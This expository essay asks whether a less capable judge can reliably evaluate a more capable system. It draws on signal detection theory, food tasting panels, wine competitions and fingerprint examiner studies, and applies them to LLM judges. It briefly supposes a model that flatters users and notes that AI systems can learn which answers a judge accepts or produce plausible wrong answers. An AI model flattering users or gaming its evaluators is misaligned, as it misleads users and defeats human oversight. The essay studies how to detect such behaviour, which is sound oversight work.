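# Can Evaluators Reliably Tell Apart Systems More Capable Than Themselves?

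## Measuring whether a judge can tell two things apart

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that do a task better than they do. Most supervision is grading, in which an expert, a paid rater or another language model reads the work and gives a verdict. Any of these graders can be less capable than the system they are grading. But some supervision needs only a comparison, such as which of two models writes sounder code, or whether a model still behaves as it did before its last round of training. Making these comparisons may not require the skill to write the code.

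The *judge* is the person, panel or model that evaluates, and the *judged system* is the person, program or model being evaluated. The *capability gap* is how much better the judged system is than the judge at the task itself. The question is when a judge that is worse at the task than the judged system can still give reliable verdicts.

### Noticing, ranking and passing

The easiest task for a judge is usually to notice that two systems differ. Any perceptible difference is enough, even one unrelated to quality, such as the length of the answers. To say which system is better, the judge must perceive a difference in something that increases with quality. A reader who knows no chemistry can see that two explanations of a reaction disagree without knowing which is right. To say whether either system is good enough, the judge also needs a fixed standard, because the better of two bridge designs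 may still be unsafe.

A judge may be asked about the quality of a piece of work or about a system's disposition, its stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or accepting correction. The judge can assess an essay's quality by reading that essay, but can seldom identify a disposition from one conversation. A model that flatters users in one conversation out of twenty looks the same in the other nineteen as a model that never does. The judge therefore has to classify many conversations and compare rates, and errors in classifying them affect the comparison.

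### Repeatable and correct

A judge who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly repeatable, giving the same verdict every time on the same material, but may be wrong half the time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows with a small experiment that repeatability and accuracy are easy to confuse when nobody has the right answers. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known in advance, and had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient of internal consistency that designers of school tests have long used and that evaluators might mistake for the reliability of an AI judge. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers, although the model got 4.7% of the items wrong. In simulations at the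 same error rate, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, so it mostly reflected the answers being marked.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers to the same question measures only the randomness in how it generates text, not whether the answers are correct. To learn whether a judge is correct, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning the right answer known independently of the judge. Forensic scientists have the same difficulty, because in real casework no one knows for certain who left a fingerprint. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) describes their solution, which is to test examiners on prints whose source the researchers recorded beforehand. For AI, the equivalents are programs with reliable tests, proofs that a computer can check, and errors planted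 on purpose. Such ground truth gets scarcer as the capability gap widens, which is a large part of why more capable systems are hard to evaluate.

### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory is the standard method for measuring how well a judge tells two things apart when the correct answers are known. It uses only the judge's verdicts and the correct answers, with no term for the judge's own ability to do the task, so it applies equally to a taster, a fingerprint examiner and a language model.

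*A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) uses rancid food to explain why two things can be hard to tell apart. A taster receives one sample at a time, either fresh or very slightly rancid, and must say which it is. The taster's impression of how rancid a sample is varies between tastings even when the food is the same, because saliva dilutes it by varying amounts, the tongue adapts, and the memory of earlier samples fades. Over many tastings, the impressions of the fresh samples form a bell curve, and those of the rancid samples form another, centred a little higher. The two curves overlap, so a fresh sample can sometimes taste more rancid than a rancid one.

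Discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves divided by their common standard deviation, so it expresses the difference in units of the judge's noise. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the judge is guessing, even if the judge believes otherwise. At d' = 3 the curves hardly overlap.

The taster still has to turn an impression into a verdict, and for that needs a criterion: a point on the scale above which the answer is "rancid". Saying "rancid" of a rancid sample is a hit, and saying it of a fresh one is a false alarm. (The other two outcomes are a miss and a correct rejection.) The hit rate is the share of the rancid curve that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the fresh curve that lies above it. An experimenter who knows both rates can work back to the distance between the curves:

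d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example with 60 trials of each type, 47 hits and 21 false alarms. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35. Their z-values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d' is 1.17.

Both rates are necessary because the percentage of correct answers mixes discriminability with the criterion. Robson and colleagues point out that if 1% of patients have a disease, a doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy is right 99% of the time without showing any ability to diagnose it. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a less extreme example of two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms.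 With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%. But d' is about 2 for both, so the second person scores lower only because they say "old" more readily.

The same arithmetic applies to Zhu's AI judge, which accepted 99.9% of the checklist items that were present in an answer and 10.4% of those that were absent, giving a d' of roughly 4.3. On average, the judge discriminated very well but used too lenient a criterion, so the natural remedy is a stricter standard. The average hides an uneven spread of errors, though, with 25 of the 85 falling on just five of the 130 checklist lines.

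### Where the criterion goes

A sensible judge moves the criterion according to how common the signal is and what each error costs. Landy derives the best position for a judge who wants to maximise the average payoff. Measured upwards from the centre of the no-signal curve, it is

d'/2 + (1/d') × ln(prior odds × cost ratio)

where the prior odds are the odds against a signal, and the cost ratio is what a false alarm costs relative to a miss. With even odds and equal costs the logarithm is zero, and the criterion sits midway between the curves.

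The best criterion depends heavily on how rare the signal is. Suppose a judge with a d' of 2 is looking for something present in 1% of cases. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is so strict that the judge catches only about one signal in ten. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion moves back to the midpoint, and the judge catches 84% of signals but also flags 16% of the cases without one. In a thousand cases, that means about eight true alarms and 157 false ones. Airport baggage screeners and radiologists face this trade-off, and Landy reports that people typically move the criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

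A shift in the judge's criterion can also look like a change in the model's disposition. Suppose the same judge, with the criterion at the midpoint, reads conversations for flattery. If the true rate of flattery is 5%, the judge flags about 19% of conversations, most of them wrongly. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the judge flags about 23%. But the same rise would occur with no change in the model if the judge became less strict by about an eighth of a standard deviation between the two readings. Mixing old and new conversations at random, and hiding which are which, protects against this drift.

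### The ROC curve

Moving the criterion from strict to lenient raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a judge who cannot discriminate, the curve is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A better judge's curve bows towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. In Wichchukit and O'Mahony's example, a taster with 30% false alarms has 68% hits for one food and 80% for a slightly more rancid one, which corresponds to d' values of about 1.0 and 1.4.

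Experimenters can plot the curve by asking how sure the judge is of each answer, instead of persuading the judge to adopt a new criterion for every point. They count only the "certain" answers as positive for the first point, the "certain" and "fairly sure" answers for the second, and so on. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and it does not require both distributions to be normal and equally wide.

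That assumption often fails. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials on three small language models, treating the probability a model gave its own answer as the impression, and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The two curves had unequal widths in all 42 conditions. Cacioli therefore fitted a variant of d' that allows for unequal widths, and concluded from it that Mistral-7B discriminated better than Llama-3-8B (1.97 against 1.39). But Llama had the larger area under the ROC curve (0.773 against 0.713). Cacioli also warns that Mistral's fitted value shifts a lot depending on how the data are grouped, so the area seems the safer guide there. A single d' computed from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate would not have revealed the unequal widths.

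### From thresholds to comparisons

The idea predates radar. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner studied how small a difference in weight people could notice. As Wixted recounts, Fechner explained their errors with the mathematics of measurement error, which he borrowed from astronomy and physics. He supposed that the felt heaviness of a weight fluctuates around a true value, so a lighter weight sometimes really does feel heavier than a heavier one. Later threshold theories instead assumed that an observer detects every difference above some limit and guesses below it.

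In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone saw that the method needs no physical scale. If 76% of people prefer one brand to another, that proportion alone determines a psychological distance between the two. Thurstone's "law of comparative judgement" makes it possible to put the quality of essays or arguments on a scale, even though it can't be physically measured. Psychologists began treating the criterion separately in the 1950s, when they adopted methods that engineers had developed for detecting aircraft on noisy radar screens.

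### Choosing between two

Thurstone's set-up survives as the two-option forced choice. The judge receives both items, one of each type, and must say which is the rancid one, or the better one. "I can't tell" is not an allowed answer. The judge compares two impressions and picks the stronger. The average difference between them is d', and since both impressions are noisy, the noise in the difference is √2 times as large as in either alone. Hence, as Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, sets out:

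proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to the given point. A d' of 1 gives 76% correct, 1.5 gives 86%, 2 gives 92% and 3 gives 98%. The same judge, shown single items and using a neutral criterion, would get only 69% right at a d' of 1. Landy also proves a neat identity: the proportion correct in a forced choice equals the area under the ROC curve for single items. Both are the probability that a randomly chosen signal makes a stronger impression than a randomly chosen non-signal.

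Forced choice largely removes the effect of a judge's criterion, because one of the two samples is always rancid and the judge only has to pick which one. It also gets information from judges who believe they have none. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (Schmidt, 2013) argues that people's reports of having "not seen" something in vision experiments depend on where they set their criterion as well as on what they perceived. The same applies to a reviewer who reports no difference between two model outputs, and who may do much better than chance when made to choose.

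Forced choices can still be biased, because people often favor the first or the second item regardless of content. Language models used as judges have position biases too, and the usual precaution is to show each pair in both orders. A forced choice also cannot show whether either item is good enough.

### How many comparisons

Suppose an evaluator wants to establish that a judge does better than guessing. The usual design allows a pure guesser at most a 5% chance of passing (a one-sided 5% test) and gives a judge with the assumed d' an 80% chance of passing (80% power). Christensen gives an approximate formula for the number of comparisons, which for a choice between two becomes

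n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

with p the proportion correct that the judge would achieve in the long run. For d' = 1, p is 0.760, the numerator is 1.18 and the denominator 0.260, and n comes to 21. For d' = 0.2 the judge is right only 55.6% of the time. The numerator barely moves, the denominator shrinks to 0.056, and n rises to about 490. The cost grows roughly with the inverse square of d', so that halving the difference quadruples the work. (Exact binomial probabilities raise the 21 to 23, of which the judge must get at least 16 right. Tests that do not tell the judge what to look for need many more.)

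The trials must also be independent. Twenty comparisons of answers to the same question provide less evidence than twenty comparisons on different questions, because anything that misleads the judge about that question will mislead the judge every time.

A statistically significant difference can be very small. With 10,000 comparisons, a judge who is right 51.4% of the time will very probably pass the test, even though this corresponds to a d' of 0.05, which is too low to be useful for most purposes. A failure to find a difference is even easier to overinterpret. To claim that two systems are practically the same, an evaluator has to name the largest difference that would not matter and show that the true difference is smaller. Christensen gives the example of a 100-trial test, with a guessing rate of one half, that tries to show that the judge's true success rate is below two thirds. If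 the judge cannot tell the items apart at all, the test shows this 96% of the time. If the true success rate is 60%, which is still below two thirds, it does so only 38% of the time. Someone checking that an update has left a model unchanged has to do the same calculation.

### Pooling several judges

When one judge is weak, the obvious remedy is to ask more of them. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives a formula for the best that a group can do. For n equally able judges, whose errors correlate with one another to a degree ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), it reduces to

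group d' = individual d' × √(n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)))

With independent errors, this is √n. Nine judges with a d' of 1 each reach a joint d' of 3, which raises accuracy in a forced choice from 76% for one judge to 98% for the panel. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.25, the same nine reach a d' of 1.73, or 89% accuracy. Adding more judges then helps very little, because the joint d' approaches 2 as the panel grows, and four independent judges would already reach that. The formula also assumes that the panel combines its members' graded impressions optimally. A majority vote does worse because it discards how sure each judge was.

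A panel of nine copies of one language model provides less information than nine independent judges, because the copies tend to make the same errors. Different models trained on much the same text may not be much better. If every member gives higher scores to confident prose, adding members only makes the panel do so more consistently.

Sorkin tested teams of five to fifteen people on a visual detection task, and in some conditions they came close to the theoretical best. Larger teams fell further short, mainly because their members put in less effort. Combining judgements badly contributed very little to the shortfall. People were worse at allowing for correlation between judgements. When Sorkin's group offered them advice from two sets of simulated advisers, they gave more weight to the set whose members agreed with one another, even when that set carried equal or less information.

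## Tasting panels that tell apart foods they could not make

When food companies change a recipe or a supplier, they often test whether a panel of tasters can notice the difference. The tasters need to be able to smell and taste, but they do not need to know how to make the food.

A common procedure is the triangle test, in which the taster receives three samples, two of them identical, and must pick the odd one out, guessing if necessary. A taster who only guesses is right a third of the time. Marques, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques*, trace the test to 1946, when Bengtsson and Helm developed it to select tasters. Experimenters use all six possible orders equally often (AAB, ABA, BAA, and the same with A and B swapped), so habitually choosing the last sample cannot raise a taster's score.

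### Wines that differ only in their yeast

Hyma, Saerens and colleagues (2011), in *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, used triangle tests to find out whether people can taste the difference between wines fermented with different yeasts. They made all the wines from the same kind of Chardonnay juice concentrate and varied the yeast. The first experiment compared a wine made with a commercial wine yeast to one made with a laboratory strain. Sixty-five people did six tests each and gave about 164 correct answers out of 390, or 42%. Guessing would give about 130 on average, and a result this high would happen by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

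The 65 tasters' scores varied about as much as they would if everyone were equally able, so the result probably did not depend on a few gifted people. However, six triangle tests per person are too few to rule out moderate differences in ability. Neither the position of the odd glass nor the choice of bottle had a significant effect.

In another experiment, 51 people compared wines made with four wine yeasts and four wild yeasts, three from oak trees and one from a patient's blood. They picked the odd glass 40% of the time when both yeasts were wild, 47% when both were wine yeasts, and 56% when there was one of each. They were best at telling apart wines whose yeasts came from different genetic groups, and they needed no knowledge of genetics or fermentation to do it.

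### Finding the odd one and finding the strongest

The score of 42% is low in large part because of the question asked. In a three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC) test, the taster again receives three samples, two of them identical, but the experimenter asks which has the most of a named attribute, such as sweetness. A guesser is still right a third of the time, but someone who can taste a slight difference does much better than in a triangle test.

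The reason is that the taster uses a different decision rule for each question. Suppose the taster perceives the sweetness of two plain samples as 1.0 and 2.2, and that of a slightly sweetened one as 2.6. If asked for the sweetest, the taster picks the highest value and is right. If asked for the odd one out, the taster finds the two samples that seem most alike and names the third. The closest pair is 2.2 and 2.6, so the taster wrongly names a plain sample. To get this triangle right, the taster needs the two plain samples to seem closer to each other than either does to the sweetened one, and noise often prevents that.

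*Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2025) gives examples in which a taster with a d' of about 1 gets 42 out of 100 triangle tests right, but 64 out of 100 3-AFC tests. The yeast tasters' 42% therefore corresponds to a d' of about 1, if the wines differed along a single dimension.

The triangle test does even worse with small differences. When d' is near zero, the 3-AFC score rises above one third in proportion to d', while the triangle score rises in proportion to its square. Christensen's sample-size formula gives about 200 triangle tests or 15 3-AFC tests to detect a d' of 1 at a 5% significance level with 80% power. Detecting a d' of 0.5 takes about 2,700 triangle tests or 65 3-AFC tests.

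This difference between the tests once puzzled sensory scientists, who called it the paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators. Tasters who seemed unable to tell samples apart in a triangle test could do so when asked to pick the strongest one. The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters resolved the paradox by working out the decision rule for each task, according to an *Obituary* (2022) in *Chemical Senses*.

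Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested the explanation directly. Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in a fragrance chemical. Each set combined a standard concentration with one of six others, and the same people judged the same kinds of set under three instructions: find the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. Averaged over the six concentrations, they were right 47% of the time when looking for the odd strip and 65% when looking for the strongest or weakest. Frijters then converted each score into a d' using the decision rule for that task. A tenfold change in concentration corresponded to a d' of about 3.9 under the "odd" instruction and 3.6 under the other two, and the difference was not significant.

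Everyone looked for the odd strip first and scored better later, but practice does not seem to have sharpened their sense of smell. If it had, d' should have gone up, and it was if anything slightly lower.

Frijters also gave people sets of three identical strips and asked which smelled strongest. They chose the first 43% of the time and the last 20%, because the nose adapts to a smell within seconds.

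People can even do better than their own triangle test scores by choosing the sample they prefer. In *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity* (1992), people received two samples of distilled water and one of tap water. They chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they picked it as the odd one. Geelhoed, Ennis and MacRae, in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, also attributed this to the decision rule, because choosing a favourite means choosing the top of a scale. When they gave the preference task the structure of a triangle test, the advantage disappeared. In the model that best fitted their results, everyone had the same d' but a quarter of the people preferred distilled water, so tasters could perceive the same difference and still disagree about which water was better.

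A taster who is asked whether two samples are the same must decide how large a difference counts as "different". Wichchukit and O'Mahony explain that this cutoff varies between people and drifts over time. They describe four tasters who did more than 2,000 such tests with very weak salt solution and pure water, and all four were still relying on a personal cutoff at the end.

Naming the attribute can thus save more work than recruiting extra tasters, but someone has to know which attribute to name. A panel asked about sweetness may miss a new smell, whereas a triangle test covers any difference the tasters can perceive. An evaluator who does not know how a product has changed may therefore have to use the triangle test, even though it is weaker.

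### The same wine three times

Giving one wine the same score twice is harder than telling two wines apart. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owns a winery in California. He began to wonder how a wine could win gold at one competition and fail badly at others, according to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports tests of between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked.

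Signal detection theory predicts some of this inconsistency. A judge who scores wines one at a time has to keep the boundaries between medals steady through 30 glasses, with no second glass for comparison. Suppose a judge's impressions of one wine vary with a standard deviation of half the width of a medal band. Even if the wine belongs in the middle of its band, the judge will give all three samples the same medal only about a third of the time. Hodgson's 10% suggests most of these judges were noisier than that.

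A year later, Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed a minimum standard based on Cohen's weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Hodgson suggested 0.7 as the mark of an expert, and fewer than 30% of the judges reached it in either the American competition or a separate study by Gawel and Godden (2008), so one badly run competition is unlikely to explain the result. However, the 0.7 threshold is a convention, and kappa tends to fall when the wines differ little in quality, as KR-20 did in Zhu's simulations. Even a good taster may get a low value if most of the wines are competently made.

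Results also differ widely between competitions. *Are wine competitions reliable?* (Goode, 2009) quotes an analysis of more than 4,000 wines entered in 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three, 47% won a gold medal, but 84% of those received no award in another competition. Chance could produce a similar share of winners, because if five competitions each gave gold to a random 12% of entries, 47% of the wines entered in all five would win at least one. Panels may disagree partly because their tastes differ, for example over oak, but differing tastes cannot explain why a judge gave different scores to samples from the same bottle.

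### Choosing, training and checking a panel

Sensory scientists reduce this noise by selecting and training their tasters. Bradley, in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*, describes the triangle test as a simple and widely used way to choose a panel. In *Application of Sensory Evaluation to Understand Fresh Apple Cultivar Acceptance in Kazakhstan*, the researchers gave 28 people a single triangle test and excluded the only one who did not identify the odd sample. But someone guessing would have had a one in three chance of staying on the panel. Requiring five correct triangles out of six cuts that chance to under 2%, but a taster with a d' of 1 would then pass only about 5% of the time. Recruiters therefore need samples that differ clearly, or many more trials.

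Training gives the tasters a shared vocabulary and scale. Marques and colleagues describe a watermelon panel whose members listed attributes, agreed on definitions, and then adjusted their perceptions against chemical reference standards. In Hyma and colleagues' yeast study, six wine experts tasted some of the wines, and the researchers chose 12 attributes from their descriptions, including citrus, mushroom and "wet dog". A different panel of six experts trained for three sessions, then scored every wine twice on each attribute, from 0 to 9. The researchers subtracted each judge's average score and divided by that judge's standard deviation, so that harsh and lenient judges counted equally. The panel found the wines from wine yeasts fruity and floral, and those from wild yeasts earthy and sulphurous.

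The triangle tasters had shown that the wines differed, but the trained panel was needed to describe how. Even so, training does not settle which wine is better. Marques and colleagues note that trained tasters' views of a product do not always match consumers' preferences.

Organisers can keep checking a panel after training by repeating samples. If a judge's two scores for the same wine differ as much as their scores for two different wines, those scores are mostly noise, and the organisers can retrain the judge or give the scores less weight. The repeats have to be blind, as Hodgson's were, because a judge who recognises the second glass can repeat the first score from memory.

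### When nobody finds a difference

Hyma and colleagues also compared a wine made with a Nigerian palm-wine yeast to wines made with wild yeasts. Tasters were right in 36% of 39 triangle tests, which is not significantly better than guessing. The wines may still taste different, because with only 39 tests the researchers would miss a difference with a d' of 1 about three times in four. Their result is compatible with a d' as high as 1.5.

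Researchers testing for a difference assume there is none and check whether the data contradict that assumption. Bi and Kuesten explain that researchers testing for equivalence instead assume the difference is at least as large as a limit set in advance.

The same success rate can pass both tests or neither, depending on the number of trials. A course script from DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, compares 40 correct answers in 100 triangle tests with 80 in 200. Suppose a difference is too small to matter if the true success rate is below 47%, which corresponds to a d' below about 1.3. At the 5% level, 40 out of 100 then establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. 80 out of 200 establishes both, so the tasters can tell the products apart, but the difference is small enough to ignore.

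Equivalence can be hard to establish even when two measurements look close. In an example from Bi and Kuesten, two products have d' values of 2.49 and 2.08 against the same control, and the limit for equivalence is a difference of 1. The measured difference is only 0.41, but both values are uncertain enough that the equivalence test falls just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.052).

The samples must also differ only in the change being studied. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that if the raw materials or production methods vary too, nobody can tell which difference the panel noticed. An unrelated difference can make a harmless change look important.

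Even a successful equivalence test covers only differences the tasters can perceive. Two batches of chicken may taste the same even if only one contains salmonella. Bi and Kuesten note that food producers typically combine tasting with microbiological and instrumental tests.

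## Fingerprint examiners and untrained judges

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search a database for similar prints, but a human examiner decides whether any of them comes from the same finger. The crime-scene print, or latent, is often smudged, distorted or incomplete. The comparison print is usually taken with ink or a scanner and is much clearer. Prints of the same finger can therefore look different, and prints of different fingers can look alike.

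Psychologists have compared trained examiners with untrained people by showing both groups the same pairs of fingerprints. Because the researchers know which pairs match, they can see which mistakes the untrained judges make and whether extra time or extra judges help. The experiments do not test whether a weak judge can evaluate a more capable system, because neither group judges the other.

### Forty-four examiners and forty-four novices

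Robson and colleagues recruited 44 practising examiners and matched each with a novice of the same age, gender and education. Each examiner and the matched novice saw the same 24 pairs of prints, half from the same finger and half from different fingers. The researchers chose all the pairs for their difficulty. Participants rated each pair from 1 (sure different) to 12 (sure same), and a rating of 7 or more counted as "same". They had limited time, and the examiners worked without their usual tools.

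The examiners said "same" to 77% of the same-finger pairs and the novices to 70%, so on these pairs training made little difference. But the examiners correctly rejected 88% of the different-finger pairs, and the novices only 48%. These rates give the following values of d':

examiners: z(0.769) − z(0.118) = 0.74 + 1.18 = 1.92

novices: z(0.703) − z(0.521) = 0.53 − 0.05 = 0.48

The novices were also more willing to say that two prints came from the same finger, but a stricter criterion would not have closed the gap. With a d' of 0.48, if they had been strict enough to match the examiners' 12% false alarm rate, they would have recognised only about 24% of the same-finger pairs.

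### Look-alikes

The different-finger pairs were hard because the prints resembled each other. *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching* (Thompson and Tangen, 2014) isolated the effect of resemblance by showing 20 examiners and 20 novices three kinds of pair: two prints of one finger, two prints from different people paired at random, and two prints from different people that a search of the Australian national database had returned as similar. Novices did about as well on the random pairs as on the matching pairs, but about 30 percentage points worse on the similar pairs. Examiners did 11 percentage points better on the similar pairs than on the matching pairs. The gap between novices and examiners was wider in an earlier experiment, *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011), where novices accepted 55% of similar pairs as matches and examiners accepted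 three out of 444.

Examiners are reluctant to say "same", and that alone can lead a judge to reject many look-alikes. In another of Thompson and Tangen's experiments, people studied 50 prints one at a time. Five minutes later, they had to pick out new impressions of the same fingers from among unfamiliar prints. Examiners correctly rejected 75% of the unfamiliar prints but recognised only 33% of the familiar ones, while novices scored 52% on both. Both groups were close to guessing, so the examiners' higher rejection rate is not good evidence of expertise.

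Trainees also seem to become more cautious before they become more skilled. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014) describes new trainees who had taken a five-week course or had six months' experience. These trainees said "different" more often than novices but were no better at telling matching prints from non-matching ones. Trainees with an average of three and a half years' experience were about as accurate as examiners with 17 years' experience.

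A little training can improve discrimination on easier material. Stevenage and Pitfield (2016), in *Data from a fingerprint matching task*, trained 28 students in a procedure that experts had described. The trained students got 86% of same-finger pairs and 79% of different-finger pairs right, compared to 82% and 64% for 26 untrained students, so d' was about 1.9 with training and 1.3 without. The different-finger pairs shared a general pattern, such as a whorl or a loop, but were not found by searching a huge database for the closest match, and 12 experts made almost no mistakes on them.

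Extra time helps examiners more than novices. When Thompson and Tangen let people look for 60 seconds instead of two, accuracy rose by 19.5% for examiners and 6.8% for novices. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (2020), Tangen, Kent and Searston gave 36 examiners and 36 novices 20 seconds for most pairs and no limit for the last four. With no time limit, examiners judged both matches and look-alikes more accurately. Novices recognised slightly more matches but also accepted more look-alikes.

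The table gives the results of the experiments that report both rates, with d' calculated from the group averages.

| Task | Judges | "Same" when the finger was the same | "Same" when the fingers were different | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs, limited time (Robson) | Examiners | 77% | 12% | 1.9 |
| | Novices | 70% | 52% | 0.5 |
| Second print shown five seconds after the first (Thompson and Tangen) | Examiners | 54% | 18% | 1.0 |
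| | Novices | 62% | 55% | 0.2 |
| Look-alikes, 20 seconds (Tangen) | Examiners | 71% | 8.5% | 1.9 |
| | Novices | 71% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Look-alikes, no time limit (Tangen) | Examiners | 85% | 2.8% | 2.9 |
| | Novices | 76% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Easier pairs (Stevenage and Pitfield) | Experts | 99.5% | 0% | too high to estimate |
| | Novices | 82% | 36% | 1.3 |

The novices' d' ranges from 0.2 to 1.3, so it describes how these people did on these prints rather than a general ability. An AI judge's score on one set of answers may likewise not hold for another. AI systems also produce wrong answers that look correct, such as a proof with one false step that seems valid to a reader who cannot follow it. A judge may do well when tested on randomly chosen wrong answers and still accept most of the plausible ones.

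The error rates themselves do not carry over to AI systems, because a system can learn which answers a judge accepts, while nobody designed the prints to deceive. Searching a fingerprint database comes closest to this, since the search returns the most similar prints out of tens of millions, and a bigger database contains closer look-alikes. The participants also had to judge each pair separately, while someone evaluating AI systems can often compare two answers and choose the better one. These experiments did not measure how well novices do at that, which depends on how much of the difference they can perceive.

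### Majority votes among novices

Tangen and colleagues also used their data to test whether groups do better than individuals. For each pair of prints, they drew random groups of three to 35 people from the same category and took the majority verdict. When examiners had 20 seconds per pair, groups missed up to 12 percentage points fewer matches than individuals. Their false alarm rate was also up to 8 points lower than the individual rate of 8.5%. Groups of nine achieved most of the gain.

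Larger groups of novices recognised up to 19 percentage points more of the matching pairs, but even groups of 35 accepted about half of the look-alikes. Treated as a single judge with 90% hits and 50% false alarms, the crowd has a d' of about 1.3, compared with 1.9 for a single examiner who had the same 20 seconds.

Adding judges to a majority vote improves accuracy on pairs that most judges get right but reduces it on pairs that most get wrong. If each novice has a 60% chance of wrongly accepting a particular look-alike, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of 35 about 89% of the time. This happens even if the judges' errors on that pair are independent.

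The results without a time limit show the harm directly. Individual novices accepted 60% of look-alikes and groups of three accepted 79%, while their recognition of matches rose only from 76% to 79%. Groups of three examiners recognised 96% of matches, up from 85%, and accepted no look-alikes, down from 2.8%. However, only three people of each kind saw each pair without a time limit, so the group figures rest on 24 look-alikes. The rise to 79% is larger than voting alone would be expected to produce, and some of it may be chance. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller figure for the novices, an increase of up to 11%.)

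Following the most confident member instead of the majority gave novices their largest gain in discrimination when they had no time limit, but they were still far behind the examiners.

### Testing examiners with known prints

After a fingerprint was misidentified in the 2004 Madrid bombing investigation, an FBI review committee recommended measuring examiners' accuracy. Since then, researchers have mainly used black-box studies, which record examiners' verdicts on prints of known origin but not how the examiners reached them.

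*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large study of examiners' accuracy. It gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each and several weeks to compare them. The different-finger pairs came from difficult searches of an FBI database covering 58 million people. In 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, examiners wrongly declared six matches, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of same-finger pairs, and 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once. Yet 65% of participants said they were not aware of ever making a wrong exclusion since their training.

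The newest study of this kind is *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025). They wanted to know whether false matches had become more common, because the FBI's newer search system covers more prints and finds closer look-alikes. They gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, 80 of them from different fingers. False matches made up 0.2% of the responses to different-finger pairs, with no sign of an increase, and wrong exclusions made up 4.2% of the responses to same-finger pairs. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that 0.2% of the 11,394 responses to different-finger pairs is only about 20 errors, and that a single participant made most of them.

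Laboratories often have a second examiner verify a match, which helps only if the two do not make the same mistakes. No two examiners made the same false match in either study, but some wrongly excluded the same pairs. If these errors were independent, two examiners in the 2011 study would both wrongly exclude a same-finger pair 0.56% of the time (0.075 squared). The researchers allowed for some pairs being harder than others and estimated 0.85%.

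Examiners do make the same false matches on some look-alike prints. Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) summarises Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu's study of the results of a mandatory test taken by 125 fingerprint agencies. The test included two pairs of very similar prints from different fingers. Of the agencies that gave a verdict, 15.9% wrongly declared a match on one pair and 28.1% on the other. A second examiner with the same 28% chance of error would confirm more than a quarter of the false matches on that pair. Two pairs are too few to estimate examiners' overall error rate, but they show that an average can conceal much higher error rates on particular pairs.

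Examiners are fairly consistent with themselves. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners judged some of the same pairs again after about seven months. They repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed verdicts became "inconclusive".

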